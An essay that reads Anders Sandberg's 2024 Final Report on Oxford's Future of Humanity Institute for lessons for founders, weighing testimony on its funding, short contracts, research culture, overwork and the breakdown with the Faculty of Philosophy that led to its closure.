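# Lessons for future research institutes in the 2024 Final Report of the Future of Humanity Institute

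## The institute, its closure and the Final Report

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University that studied the long-term prospects of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed on 16 April 2024. Its researchers came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics, economics and other fields, and many of the questions they studied had no dedicated department. When the institute closed, Anders Sandberg, who had worked there almost from the start, published a Final Report on its history and research, with a few pages of advice for anyone who might want to build a similar institute.

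FHI's central subject was existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its long-term potential. Some of this work was empirical, such as a study that used the fossil record to estimate an upper limit on how often natural hazards could drive humans extinct, and concluded that the dangers people create are probably larger. Other work was about method. Sandberg and two colleagues examined how safety assessments should account for the chance that the underlying calculations are wrong, and applied their analysis to real particle accelerators. If a physicist calculates a one-in-a-billion chance that an accelerator destroys the planet, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, the possibility of a mistake matters far more than the calculated number.

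In its first years, FHI worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs or implants that improve memory. From about 2011 its main focus shifted to the safety of artificial intelligence, and later to AI governance and engineered pandemics. Near the end, a small group began studying whether digital minds could have moral claims on us. FHI staff also did a lot of field-building, which means turning a neglected question into a research field with its own people, agenda, organisations and money.

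### Martin's gift and the Faculty

FHI's initial funding came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had become a futurist and philanthropist. According to *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a November 2024 article by the journalist Tom Ough, Bostrom heard through a fellow philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that Martin meant to fund research on the future at Oxford, and made his case to the university's development office. FHI legend has it that Bostrom also sat next to Martin at a donors' dinner and won him over, though the details are now hazy. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it paid for a few people at FHI for three years.

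Martin funded FHI through the James Martin 21st Century School (now the Oxford Martin School), a new body that supported interdisciplinary institutes across the university. In the Final Report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) puts the initial grant and its extensions at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. FHI's role within the School was to look out for long-term, overarching issues, while the other institutes worked on more specific ones.

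The School funded FHI, but its organisational home was Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy (from here on, the Faculty). This seems to have been mainly because Bostrom already worked there, rather than by design. He had come to the Faculty as a postdoctoral fellow by 2003, and this post put him in a position to benefit from Martin's gift. The Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, founded in 2003, was also a natural neighbour, with staff who took a broad view of what practical ethics could cover. FHI developed within and alongside the Uehiro Centre, and the two shared an unattractive office building, Littlegate House.

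The arrangement gave the Faculty real control over FHI. Faculty members sat on the panels that appointed FHI's researchers, and FHI's grants went into a Faculty account before they could be spent. FHI could find its own donors, but it needed the Faculty's cooperation to hire staff with their money.

### From three researchers to about forty staff

FHI began with only three salaried researchers besides the director. Sandberg counts 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters from the institute between November 2005 and July 2007. He concedes that some of this work may have been done more to meet the terms of grants than to pursue the institute's own questions. The three-year project was then extended repeatedly.

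FHI grew substantially after 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people, became a bestseller and attracted donors' interest. In 2017 FHI launched a programme on the governance of AI, which became its largest team. In 2018 it added the Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years at the institute, and a scholarship scheme for Oxford doctoral students. Sandberg puts the peak at around 40 staff in the years just before the pandemic, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors, and says the office was fullest in October 2019. According to Ough, FHI was by then larger than the Faculty that housed it.

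### The closure, in order

In 2020 the Faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Sandberg gives only the year, but Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020. Ough writes that "the university" imposed the freeze, while Sandberg and the closing statement on the Future of Humanity Institute website both name the Faculty. FHI sometimes negotiated an exception, but it employed researchers on contracts of two or three years. An institute with such short contracts shrinks quickly when it cannot replace the people who leave.

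In 2021 the AI governance team of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) spun out of Oxford to become an independent organisation. The remaining staff moved that year to Trajan House, an office building they shared with several non-profits. By June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. FHI's staff also lost the ability to update their own website in 2022.

In January 2023 an offensive email about race and intelligence that Bostrom had sent in 1996 became public. The university suspended him while it investigated, then told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist, and he returned to his duties. Late in 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI since 2019, told Ough that he learned of the closure in March 2024 from an IT worker who wanted his computer back. FHI closed on 16 April, more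 than three years after the freeze began.

### What kind of document the Final Report is

Sandberg wrote the Final Report while FHI still existed. Oxford's repository record for the Future of Humanity Institute (2024) report gives a deposit date of 12 April 2024, four days before the closure, and describes the document as an oral history and research summary. That description is fair, since 12 pages cover the institute's history and 33 cover its research, topic by topic. Shorter chapters deal with the concepts FHI coined and its work with the public, and the appendices hold old mission statements, logos and many photographs. The "Learnings" section takes up only pages 59 to 62.

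Sandberg warns on the first page that the report "will not be unbiased, nor complete, but hopefully a useful historical source." Other people who had worked at FHI gave him input, but he calls the result his own perspective and expects that colleagues would place the emphasis differently. Some of their input appears as quotations, from Bostrom on the work of the administrative team and from an unnamed member on whether anyone could copy FHI at all.

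Sandberg's position affects how to read his account. He arrived in January 2006 and stayed until the institute closed, so hardly anyone saw more of it. He also loved the institute and was an old acquaintance of its director. The two had belonged to the same online transhumanist community in the 1990s and lodged in the same house when Sandberg first came to Oxford. Nobody from the Faculty gives their side in the report.

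Under "What we did well", the first heading in "Learnings", Sandberg's main advice is to take a long view by working on topics before they become fashionable and staying with them. He argues that long-term funding with few conditions is more valuable for this than a large sum. He recommends pre-paradigmatic research, which is work on a question that has no agreed methods, journals or discipline yet. He also recommends a team with varied backgrounds and disciplines, and warns against rules that admit only people with conventional academic credentials. Finally, he says that operations staff, who ran FHI's hiring, grants, events and dealings with the university, need to understand what the research is for. The best of them at FHI joined in the discussions and helped write papers.

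The Final Report lists three failures under "Where we failed". FHI did not put enough effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with the Faculty. Its staff several times made serious mistakes in messages to other parts of the university because they misjudged how people there would react. FHI also "somewhat failed" to replace its informal early structure with a more deliberate one as it grew.

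The final heading, "So, you want to start another FHI?", introduces a list of features that in Sandberg's view made the institute what it was:

- Ideas and talented people came first, and structure and planning got little attention. This sometimes backfired.
- FHI tolerated eccentrics and tried to shield them from the university's bureaucracy.
- It used short renewable contracts, so that it could take a chance on unusual people.
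- It prized insight, honesty and interest in other disciplines over credentials, mainstream acceptance and the ordinary academic career.
- It held very few meetings about planning or organisation.

Sandberg does not offer this structure as a formula. An unnamed member doubts that it would work without the right people and culture, and Sandberg ends by telling founders to ask first which important topics their organisation should aim at.

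These four pages contain very little evidence. Sandberg mostly asserts that a practice worked, without comparing FHI to an institute that did otherwise. His only statistic is a guess that FHI offered a further contract to "maybe about 30%" of the people it took on. He also gives two explanations for the closure. In the history chapter he describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but forty pages later he faults FHI for neglecting its relationship with the Faculty. Both could be true, but he doesn't say how much weight to give each.

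The list of failures in "Learnings" omits a possible intellectual failure that Sandberg raised in a more personal note. Pablo (2024) reposted the note four days after the closure in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. In it, Sandberg writes that people at FHI had developed a shared picture of the world and the future that may have needed more constant challenge. For a founder, this is arguably as important as anything about contracts or meetings.

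### The other witnesses

The forum thread is useful because former staff argued in it under their own names, within days of the closure. Its readers were hardly neutral, since effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, shared people, funders and eventually a building with FHI. But the former staff in the thread disagreed with one another, perhaps partly because they had worked at FHI in different years.

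- Nick Bostrom was director for the whole life of the institute, and he is the only person besides Sandberg quoted here who could follow its dealings with Oxford from beginning to end. He is also a party to the quarrel. During his suspension in 2023 the university forbade him to contact his colleagues, so he has a gap close to the end.

- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh managed research programmes and dealt with the Faculty on FHI's behalf. The CV on the Future of Humanity Institute's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* page dates his posts from September 2011 to April 2015, and from October 2014 he was also running a sister centre at Cambridge. He knew the relationship from the inside at an earlier stage, but had left his FHI post about five years before the freeze.

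- Carrick Flynn came to FHI as a volunteer with a Yale law degree and took on administrative work. He was there in 2017 for the launch of the AI governance programme, and CSET's *Carrick Flynn*, a staff page at the Georgetown University centre where he later worked, lists him as founding assistant director of the organisation that grew out of it. He puts his time at FHI at three and a half years. He saw the paperwork of the expansion at first hand; whether he was still there when the freeze began is unclear.

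- Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, was a co-author of FHI reports by 2014 and led the Research Scholars Programme from 2018. He resigned in August 2021, so he experienced the boom and then the first months of the freeze as a senior member of staff. His resignation letter, which he showed to Ough, predates the closure by more than two years. That makes it better evidence of what insiders thought at the time than anything written in 2024.

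- Tom Ough is the only outsider to have told the story at length. He visited FHI as a young newspaper reporter in the mid-2010s and interviewed Bostrom, Sandberg and many others for his article. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of his book *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, gives a fuller version and adds critics, among them Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who thinks much of FHI's work was poor. Through him come several shorter testimonies: Niel Bowerman, assistant director from 2015 to 2017; Tanya Singh, who held senior operations posts from 2017 to June 2022; and Jan Kulveit, a researcher from 2018 to 2023. Some of his other sources are anonymous, and most are from FHI's side.

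- The university has contributed least. When Ough sent it detailed questions, he got back the short statement it had already issued, which thanks FHI for an "important contribution to this emerging field" and puts the closure down to a regular review of how Oxford organises its research. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the Faculty in 2018, declined to comment. The one specific reason in circulation, that Oxford lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, comes from Bostrom's account of what the university told him. Oxford has not contradicted it.

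## How FHI chose topics, hired people and organised itself

### From neglected question to research field

Sandberg wants founders to start on topics before they become fashionable, but many topics are probably neglected for good reason, so FHI needed some way to choose. In FHI's first progress report, from April 2006, Bostrom described an "opportunistic research agenda" that favoured questions FHI could analyse and where new insights would help humanity most. FHI's 2016 website, which Sandberg quotes, made the test more explicit. A question had to be critically important for the future and unduly neglected, and the researchers needed some idea of how to answer it.

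FHI's researchers put a lot of effort into choosing topics because they thought the best option is often many times more valuable than the second best. Sandberg says that finding out which option is better can be worth up to half the difference in their value. He doesn't derive the figure, but it follows if the alternative is to choose blindly between two options. Suppose one project is worth 100 and the other 10. Choosing by coin flip gets you 55 on average and knowing the better project gets you 100, so the knowledge is worth up to 45, which is half the difference of 90.

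Sandberg compares what came next to raising seedlings in a greenhouse. FHI's researchers showed that progress on a topic was possible, set out research directions and attracted able people. Once the topic could survive elsewhere, they let it go and started on another. Human enhancement was one of the topics they let go. Around 2010 academics and the public were still very interested in it, but FHI's researchers had come to think that AI and global catastrophes mattered more, and the academic debate had settled into fixed positions. Sandberg kept publishing on enhancement, while most of the institute moved on.

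AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should handle AI, went through more of the cycle than any other topic. FHI researchers had already built a model of a race between AI projects, in which a winner-takes-all prize pushes competitors to neglect safety. In 2017 Allan Dafoe joined to set up a dedicated programme, and his team wrote a research agenda that gave other people questions to work on. A workshop on malicious uses of AI led to an influential report in 2018. That year Jeffrey Ding also published a study of China's AI capabilities that corrected several common misconceptions.

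The team became known as the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI. In its annual report for 2018, GovAI still described the field as "in its infancy". A year later it was bringing people in through a fellowship, research jobs, collaborations and visits by senior academics. By the end of 2020 it had nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators, and it had published 15 academic papers and a syllabus that year. The team left Oxford in 2021 to escape the Faculty's restrictions, so we don't know whether FHI would otherwise have judged it ready to leave.

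It is hard to say how much of this depended on FHI. Sandberg concedes that FHI was often not the only early actor, and that outside associates did much of the field-building. Ough thinks AI governance would have emerged without FHI, but later and with fewer trained people. His claim about timing seems plausible to me, though it can't be tested.

 

The Final Report also contains little about research topics that failed to grow into fields. FHI ran a workshop in 2007 on whole brain emulation (copying the structure of a brain into software) and published a roadmap for it the next year. Activity has increased since, but Sandberg still calls the field small and somewhat specialised. He doesn't give the number of topics FHI tried for each one that became a field, which a founder would want to know.

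### Money

Sandberg quotes an online comment, written from FHI's side, on how the institute's early dependence on academic grants could reinforce itself. Without unrestricted money, FHI had to apply for grants that paid for less relevant work. Private donors might then judge from this work that FHI didn't deserve their support.

The project with the reinsurance company Amlin shows the drawbacks and benefits of such funding. Amlin paid FHI £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 to study the risk created by insurers relying on the same few catastrophe models. An error in one model can make many companies wrong in the same way at the same time. The team produced a scoring system for this risk in 2015. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit", and another Oxford institute later took it over. A photograph from January 2014 shows seven people on the Amlin team, which is a lot for an institute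 that size. But Sandberg apparently found the subject fascinating, and it gave FHI a practical case of how people should reason with models they know to be flawed.

Unrestricted money mattered for hiring too. *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) describes a £1.6 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism that became FHI's most important donor. FHI was spending about £1 million a year, and most of its income came from academic grants that arrived in unpredictable lumps. It planned to use £1 million of the new grant to raise its unrestricted reserves from £327,000 to £1.327 million, or from about four months of spending to about sixteen. With these reserves, FHI could offer someone a job before it knew whether a grant application had succeeded, and keep paying a researcher if one grant ended before the next began.

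The much larger grant of 2018 came with more conditions. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) lists its purposes as AI risk, biosecurity and the study of humanity's long-term strategy, although Sandberg describes the funder's money as "generous and unrestricted". The largest parts were for the Research Scholars Programme and for staff in biosecurity and AI governance. The university's announcement, Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), mentions £6 million up front, with further funds earmarked for recruitment. FHI wanted to do all of these things, so the conditions probably didn't distort its research, but they did make much of the money depend on its ability to hire.

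FHI soon lost that ability. Sandberg says, without giving an amount, that a large part of the grant remained unspent, first because the Faculty had limited capacity to process new hires and then because of the freeze. An anonymous commenter in the forum thread inferred that FHI had at least £10 million in the bank in 2020, but this is probably too high because the funder paid in stages.

| Period | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
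|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | James Martin's School | £1.3m | Founding grant and extensions |
| 2012–2014 | James Martin's School | £1.2m | Long-range effects of technology |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin | £0.9m | Shared errors in insurance models |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, a non-profit | $1.8m | Grants to FHI researchers |
| After 2014 | European Research Council | €2m | Decisions under extreme uncertainty |
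| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6m | Reserves and junior staff |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Up to £13.3m | Mostly new staff and scholars |

The best evidence for Sandberg's ranking is the order of events. Bostrom worked on *Superintelligence* from 2009 to 2014, when FHI relied on fairly small grants. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant, it considered the book FHI's most significant output. Large donations did pay for the research scholars and helped the institute reach its peak size, but a founder who can't hire freely may get more from a modest reserve than from a record donation.

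### Short contracts and unusual hires

FHI relied on short contracts because, as Sandberg puts it, "firing people is basically impossible within the University". If an unusual hire didn't work out, FHI could let the contract expire. Sandberg also thinks the short contracts put off careerists and attracted people who loved the work.

Sandberg guesses that FHI offered extensions to about 30% of new hires. At that rate, seven of every ten left, so keeping ten posts filled meant finding seven replacements every two or three years, or about three a year. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), the blog post he wrote as FHI closed, Sandberg admits that the short contracts were "not great career-wise" and "really bit us once we could not hire".

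The 30% is much less useful as evidence that FHI selected well. Sandberg doesn't say how many of the three accepted, or whether he counts operations staff or research scholars, whose programme lasted only two years anyway. Some of the seven may have left for better offers, and others because a grant ran out. FHI may have parted with seven people who didn't fit, or lost several good researchers.

The philosopher Richard Chappell objected in the forum thread that such contracts also screen out mid-career academics, especially those with families. Someone with a lot to offer FHI might still refuse to give up a permanent post for two years of funding. He added that refusing to risk an academic career doesn't necessarily make someone a careerist. He accepted that short contracts can suit junior researchers who haven't yet had a chance to prove themselves, and it seems right to limit them to that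 group. FHI kept some senior people for a long time, including Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord, but they had joined early, and it's impossible to count the people who never applied.

Another commenter, ClimateDoc, argued that short contracts cause anxiety and drive away capable people, and that FHI needed them mainly to get around Oxford's rules on dismissal. In this view, an institute outside a university could offer reasonable job security and still part with someone who turned out to be a bad fit. I think this undercuts most of Sandberg's case for short contracts. His remaining argument is that they filter out careerists, and Chappell has already given a reason to doubt that.

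Sandberg's advice to avoid credentialist constraints comes from the same frustration with Oxford's rules. He says it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose home discipline belonged to another faculty. He also says the university made it very hard to hire anyone without a conventional academic background, such as a postdoctoral post at an elite university. He thinks this worked against minorities and in some cases practically stopped FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. He gives no cases or numbers, and the report doesn't include the Faculty's side.

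There is better evidence that varied disciplines helped. Sandberg was a neuroscientist who, by his own account, impressed the interviewers partly because he could design websites. The doctoral scholarships went to students in subjects including law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. FHI's researchers attended insurance conferences and demography workshops, and gave technical support to the pharmacology department. None of this required people without credentials, and Bostrom cited Flynn's Yale law degree as one example of how good his administrators were.

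### Few meetings, little hierarchy

FHI's researchers had no teaching duties, and the meetings they did hold were mostly for discussing ideas. Sandberg explains in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* that whiteboards served some of the purposes that meetings serve elsewhere. He often learned of a new project by seeing it on the main whiteboard, and a quick calculation in a shared room could draw in passers-by and grow into a long collaboration. The boards had to be large, because people erase small ones too soon. Other institutes could copy this practice cheaply, but it requires people to be in the same building. FHI lost its wall of whiteboards when it moved in 2021, after the pandemic had kept most staff at home for a year.

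The lack of hierarchy had a drawback for junior researchers. In 2017, before the institute reached its peak, Open Philanthropy worried that they got little attention from anyone senior who could help them choose and carry out projects. It also thought that a substantial part of FHI's most influential work came from Bostrom. Because he already had funding and gave juniors limited guidance, it reasoned that doubling FHI's budget might produce far less than double the value. The funder added that Bostrom's choice to protect his time was deliberate and not necessarily unreasonable. But that choice fit badly with short contracts, because junior researchers had two or three years to earn an extension and perhaps little help in doing so.

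As FHI grew, it let people create their own subgroups with wide autonomy, but Sandberg thinks it needed a more deliberate structure. He says the hard part is introducing such a structure without becoming rigid or leaving every decision to the same few people. Cotton-Barratt made a related complaint in his resignation letter, calling Bostrom a bad delegator.

Operations staff absorbed much of the resulting strain. Sandberg says the best of them also contributed to the research, and the publication list partly supports this. Flynn co-wrote a proposal for sharing the profits of advanced AI, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whom Bostrom praises for his administrative work, was lead author of the study on natural extinction rates. People this committed can also work to the point of exhaustion. Bostrom recalls with admiration that Tanya Singh worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks.

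Flynn confirmed the figure in the forum thread and wrote that "no one should work this hard". He is grateful to the operations staff, who he believes kept FHI alive. But he says their sacrifices had terrible consequences for their health and family lives, and sometimes their careers. He doesn't want others to make the same sacrifices. He mostly blames Oxford, where getting one small grant into FHI's account took him 308 emails.

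Ó hÉigeartaigh puts more of the blame on FHI. He says its leaders praised people for working absurdly long hours when they should have fixed a dysfunctional situation, and that this contributed to his decision to leave. He thinks the Faculty caused only part of the administrative load, and that FHI could have dealt with the problem in his time. His account carries particular weight because he left years before the freeze, so the freeze can't have created the culture he describes. It may well have made the hours worse, and Flynn is a better witness for the later years. When Singh left, the Faculty sent a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of her hours. An institute that relies on one person working 22-hour days has no good way to replace her. Sandberg calls it "a miracle" that operations staff kept things on track, but he doesn't list overwork among FHI's failures.

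### How good was the research?

Practices like these are worth copying only if the research was good. After news of the closure, Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar, listed fourteen ideas for which he thinks FHI deserves significant credit. One is the information hazard, a piece of true information that can cause harm. Another is the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one member of a group can act alone and affect everyone. If ten careful, well-meaning laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous result safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

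Many people now use the terms on Moorhouse's list, which is good evidence of FHI's influence. The list is weaker evidence for FHI's way of working, because some of the ideas predate the institute. Bostrom published his first paper on existential risk in 2002, three years before FHI existed, and Sandberg also includes some of Bostrom's earlier ideas among the concepts "originally invented at FHI". But several entries came from other people there. Ord proposed moral trade, in which people with different moral views make deals that both sides consider improvements. The engineer Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services rather than a single agent with its own goals.

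Carla Cremer, the former research scholar who became a critic, told Ough that much of FHI's research may have been influential but was low-quality, and perhaps even harmful to people's understanding of global risk. She mainly objects that FHI divided existential risk into separate categories such as AI, pandemics and climate change. She would instead study the institutions and incentives that raise overall risk. Ough gives the example of factory farming, which profits a few companies but raises everyone's risk of a pandemic. Better protective equipment helps once an outbreak has begun but doesn't remove the cause. According to Ough, FHI usually replied that a small institute is unlikely to get quick results by working on such underlying causes.

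Cremer's claim about quality is hard to test because she criticises the whole approach, and Ough's chapter gives no example of a paper she considers bad. Moorhouse doesn't really answer the claim, because an idea can spread widely and still be wrong. Seth Baum, who works at another think tank on global catastrophes, takes a view between theirs. He told Ough that Bostrom's picture of a single AI taking over the world looked outdated, since the field seemed to be moving towards many systems. But he thought it a little harsh to call this a mistake, and said the picture might come to seem right again. He also credited FHI with backing up its public prominence with significant research.

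The disagreement is partly about what counts as good work. A commenter in the forum thread pointed out that Moorhouse's list would look very short to an ordinary philosophy faculty for almost two decades of work. Niel Bowerman, the former assistant director, told Ough that the Faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI also published conventional research, including a study of government measures against COVID-19 that Sandberg ranks among the ten most referenced papers in the history of *Science*.

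Sandberg's doubts about FHI are more useful to a founder than praise or dismissal of it. He writes in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* that FHI didn't consistently reach the deepest substance of its subjects, and that its researchers often identified a promising topic but moved on without exploring it further. The seedling method naturally carries this risk because it favours opening questions over settling them. Sandberg also worries that FHI's shared view of the world was challenged too little, which is one reason he hopes for more institutes like it, with views that differ from one another's.

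Drexler's work at FHI disputed the view of AI that Bostrom had made famous, but FHI's hiring probably encouraged agreement on the larger questions. Even Drexler came from the same transhumanist circle as Bostrom and Sandberg, and Open Philanthropy counted it as a strength that the researchers' values were aligned with effective altruism. The short contracts favoured people who, in Sandberg's words, "wanted to do what we did more than anything else", so a researcher who thought FHI was asking the wrong questions would have had little reason to stay.

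## Why the relationship with the Faculty of Philosophy broke down

Sandberg blames the closure on the Faculty's bureaucracy, but also on FHI's own neglect of university politics. Yet he also lists organisational politics, along with credentials and mainstream acceptance, among the things FHI "deemphasized", and gives this as part of the reason FHI became what it was. A founder could therefore read the same few pages both as advice to play politics down and as a warning against doing so.

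Sandberg recommends a "protective bubble" around eccentric researchers, but adds in brackets that founders shouldn't ignore institutional politics. The two pieces of advice are compatible if they apply to different people. A researcher who never thinks about the Faculty probably gets more done, as long as someone with authority thinks about it instead. At FHI, the operations staff did much of the work of maintaining relations with the Faculty, but according to Ough, everyone agreed that Bostrom spent little time on it.

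In a 2018 poem that Sandberg reprints, Bostrom complains of Oxford's "thousand meetings, thousand emails, thousand rules" but also praises its "spaces and hiding places". This suggests that he saw the bureaucracy as something to shelter in rather than as people to win over. It is harder for an institute to go unnoticed when it has forty staff and the largest donation in its faculty's history.

On communication, Sandberg recommends finding "friendly local translators and bridgebuilders", meaning people who know how another part of the university will read a message. This is sensible, but he gives no example of a message that went wrong, so a founder can't tell whether FHI offended people with its tone, its demands or its choice of recipients.

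### Friction in both directions

Carrick Flynn's 308 emails, all of which came after the funder and the university had approved the grant, show how slow the Faculty could be. FHI's staff began to joke about measuring paperwork in "Oxfords" of 308 emails each. At five minutes per email, 308 emails would take about 26 hours. This was presumably an unusually bad case, and neither Flynn nor Sandberg explains what the emails were about.

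The Faculty's slowness also did harm outside FHI. Early in the pandemic, FHI researchers set up a COVID-19 forecasting project that gave officials in several governments tailored analysis and, according to Sandberg, reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led it, wanted to add medium-range forecasts for the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university found it too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have spent it on outside software engineers. The expansion never happened.

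Kulveit told Ough (*The Anti-Catastrophe League*, 2025) that he began to worry about other risks FHI studied, because academic grants move much more slowly than a crisis. An institute that works on emergencies needs to be able to spend money within weeks, so a host that can't allow this is a poor fit even if nobody there is hostile to it.

FHI also caused plenty of friction. It once bought a SIM card for a guest and failed to cancel it, leaving the Faculty to pay the monthly charges. The university criticized FHI's staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who dealt with the Faculty for four years, wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". These lapses were minor, but they used up goodwill that FHI later needed for every exception to the freeze.

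A more basic problem was that the two organisations valued different things. Niel Bowerman contrasted the Faculty's interest in well-cited journal papers with FHI's interest in ideas that could improve the world, which explains why FHI's fame earned it little credit with the Faculty. Bostrom made a similar complaint about hiring. In his caricature, the Faculty appoints someone to teach ancient philosophy and forty years later replaces them with someone else who teaches it, whereas FHI wanted to change direction whenever its questions changed. An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers didn't seem to have much regard for the institute.

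One commenter in the forum discussion of Sandberg's report asked why FHI had to manage the relationship, since FHI brought Oxford money and prestige. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that FHI had benefited from Oxford's prestige early on and later gave back more than it had received. That may be true for the university as a whole, but the Faculty's own office had to process FHI's hires and grants, and the prestige of a bestseller about AI didn't reduce that work.

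### Who blames whom

Flynn wrote in the thread that "FHI died because Oxford killed it". Bostrom told *The Guardian* that FHI had faced "a pressure to conform" and then "a death by bureaucracy". All the former staff Ough interviewed believed that the freeze and related measures were meant to throttle FHI's work. One wondered whether people in Oxford were jealous of the institute.

These people knew FHI well, but they were guessing at the motives of officials who have never explained themselves. None of them cites a document or a conversation in which anyone at the Faculty expressed such an aim. Richard Chappell, the philosopher who criticised FHI's short contracts, called a freeze on fundraising "extremely unusual". That is a good reason to want an explanation, but it doesn't show what the officials' motives were.

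A commenter asked whether Oxford's behaviour came from fear for its reputation, jealousy, a parasitic bureaucracy or "garden variety incompetence". Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that the largest single cause of the outcome was probably garden-variety incompetence on Bostrom's part in managing the relationship.

He later explained that he had copied the phrase from the question and reversed it, because he was frustrated by a discussion that put all the blame on the university. He would have worded it differently in another context, but he stood by the claim. He also wrote that Oxford's administration wasn't good and had behaved very badly at points, but argued that this is roughly what one should expect of such an old institution with more than 10,000 employees. In his view, Bostrom knew what Oxford was like, chose to be there and benefited from its name, so he should have learned to work within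 its constraints or moved FHI elsewhere.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected strongly. He thought Bostrom had probably made many mistakes with the university, but that FHI had kept its independence and integrity for longer than any other institution in a similar position. By contrast, he thought two Cambridge centres, including the one Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped to found, had given in to outside pressure. He saw the quarrel with Oxford as largely a consequence of doing good research, and thought Bostrom had been right to accept it.

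Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that Bostrom had sometimes made real sacrifices to protect FHI's independence. But he thought Habryka was conflating different things, and that much of the administrative trouble had little to do with intellectual integrity. This seems right, because although FHI might have had to fight the Faculty to hire someone without a conventional academic background, lapses such as forgetting to cancel a SIM card did not protect its intellectual freedom. After talking privately to others who had worked at FHI, Habryka became more sympathetic. He wrote that a lack of empathy and practicality towards the university had probably hurt both sides, and warned against remembering the story as one-sided.

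Flynn still divided the blame differently from Ó hÉigeartaigh, but he urged people to take his colleague's view seriously and credited Ó hÉigeartaigh's careful diplomacy with helping to keep FHI alive. Although Flynn says Oxford killed FHI, he didn't describe FHI as easy to represent. He compared dealing with both sides to being caught between two belt grinders, one bigger than the other.

Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter of August 2021 supports Ó hÉigeartaigh on the main point. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership, but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff, and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that the institute had suffered as a result. He told Ough in 2024 that he had hoped the letter would help FHI improve, and that Bostrom had done a great job of building it.

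Carla Cremer goes further and calls Bostrom's leadership autocratic. She told Ough that stubbornness may be a good quality in a philosopher, but not in the head of an institute that has to work in a deeply political environment. She, Cotton-Barratt and Ó hÉigeartaigh had different roles at FHI, and only Cremer is hostile to its research, so their agreement is hard to dismiss as one disappointed employee's complaint.

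### What came before the freeze

Several of the best-known episodes happened too late to explain why the freeze began.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy makes the largest grant in the Faculty's history |
| 2018 | Chris Timpson becomes chair of the Faculty |
| 2019 | FHI's staff list threats to their own institute |
| 2020 | The freeze begins |
| August 2021 | Cotton-Barratt resigns |
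| November 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried's business empire collapses |
| January 2023 | Bostrom's 1996 email becomes public |
| Late 2023 | The Faculty decides not to renew the remaining contracts |

An FHI veteran told Ough that in 2019 staff listed existential risks to FHI itself in a shared online document and then voted on them. Many suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", and some specifically mentioned a hiring freeze. Someone else worried that too much of FHI's research stayed in private documents and never had a wider effect, which seems to have happened to this document too. A good number of staff had evidently seen the freeze coming, although Ough writes that it came as a shock to FHI.

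Relations were already bad before the pandemic. Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened after Timpson took over as chair in 2018. Bostrom, who didn't want to comment on individuals, said he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when the Faculty was adding rules and procedures. But Open Philanthropy also made its record grant in 2018. Any chair would have faced an institute about to hire many more people through a small philosophy office, so the timing doesn't show how much of the decline was due to the chair and how much to the money.

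The unspent part of that grant supports the less personal explanation, since Sandberg says the Faculty was struggling to process new hires even before the freeze. The Faculty may have stopped FHI's hiring and fundraising because it couldn't keep up with either. This wouldn't explain why the freeze lasted so long, or why FHI and the Faculty couldn't agree on how to use some of the money to fix the problem.

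FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to make the case to the vice-chancellor, the head of the university, for giving the institute more autonomy. FHI's staff told Ough that Oxford reacted badly. Ough tells the story after describing the freeze but gives no date, so the request could have been one of the causes of the freeze, or a later attempt to escape it that probably made things worse. Either way, FHI was using a donor to bypass the Faculty while still needing the Faculty's approval to hire. This may be the clearest example of the misjudged communication that Sandberg regrets, although he doesn't mention it in that passage.

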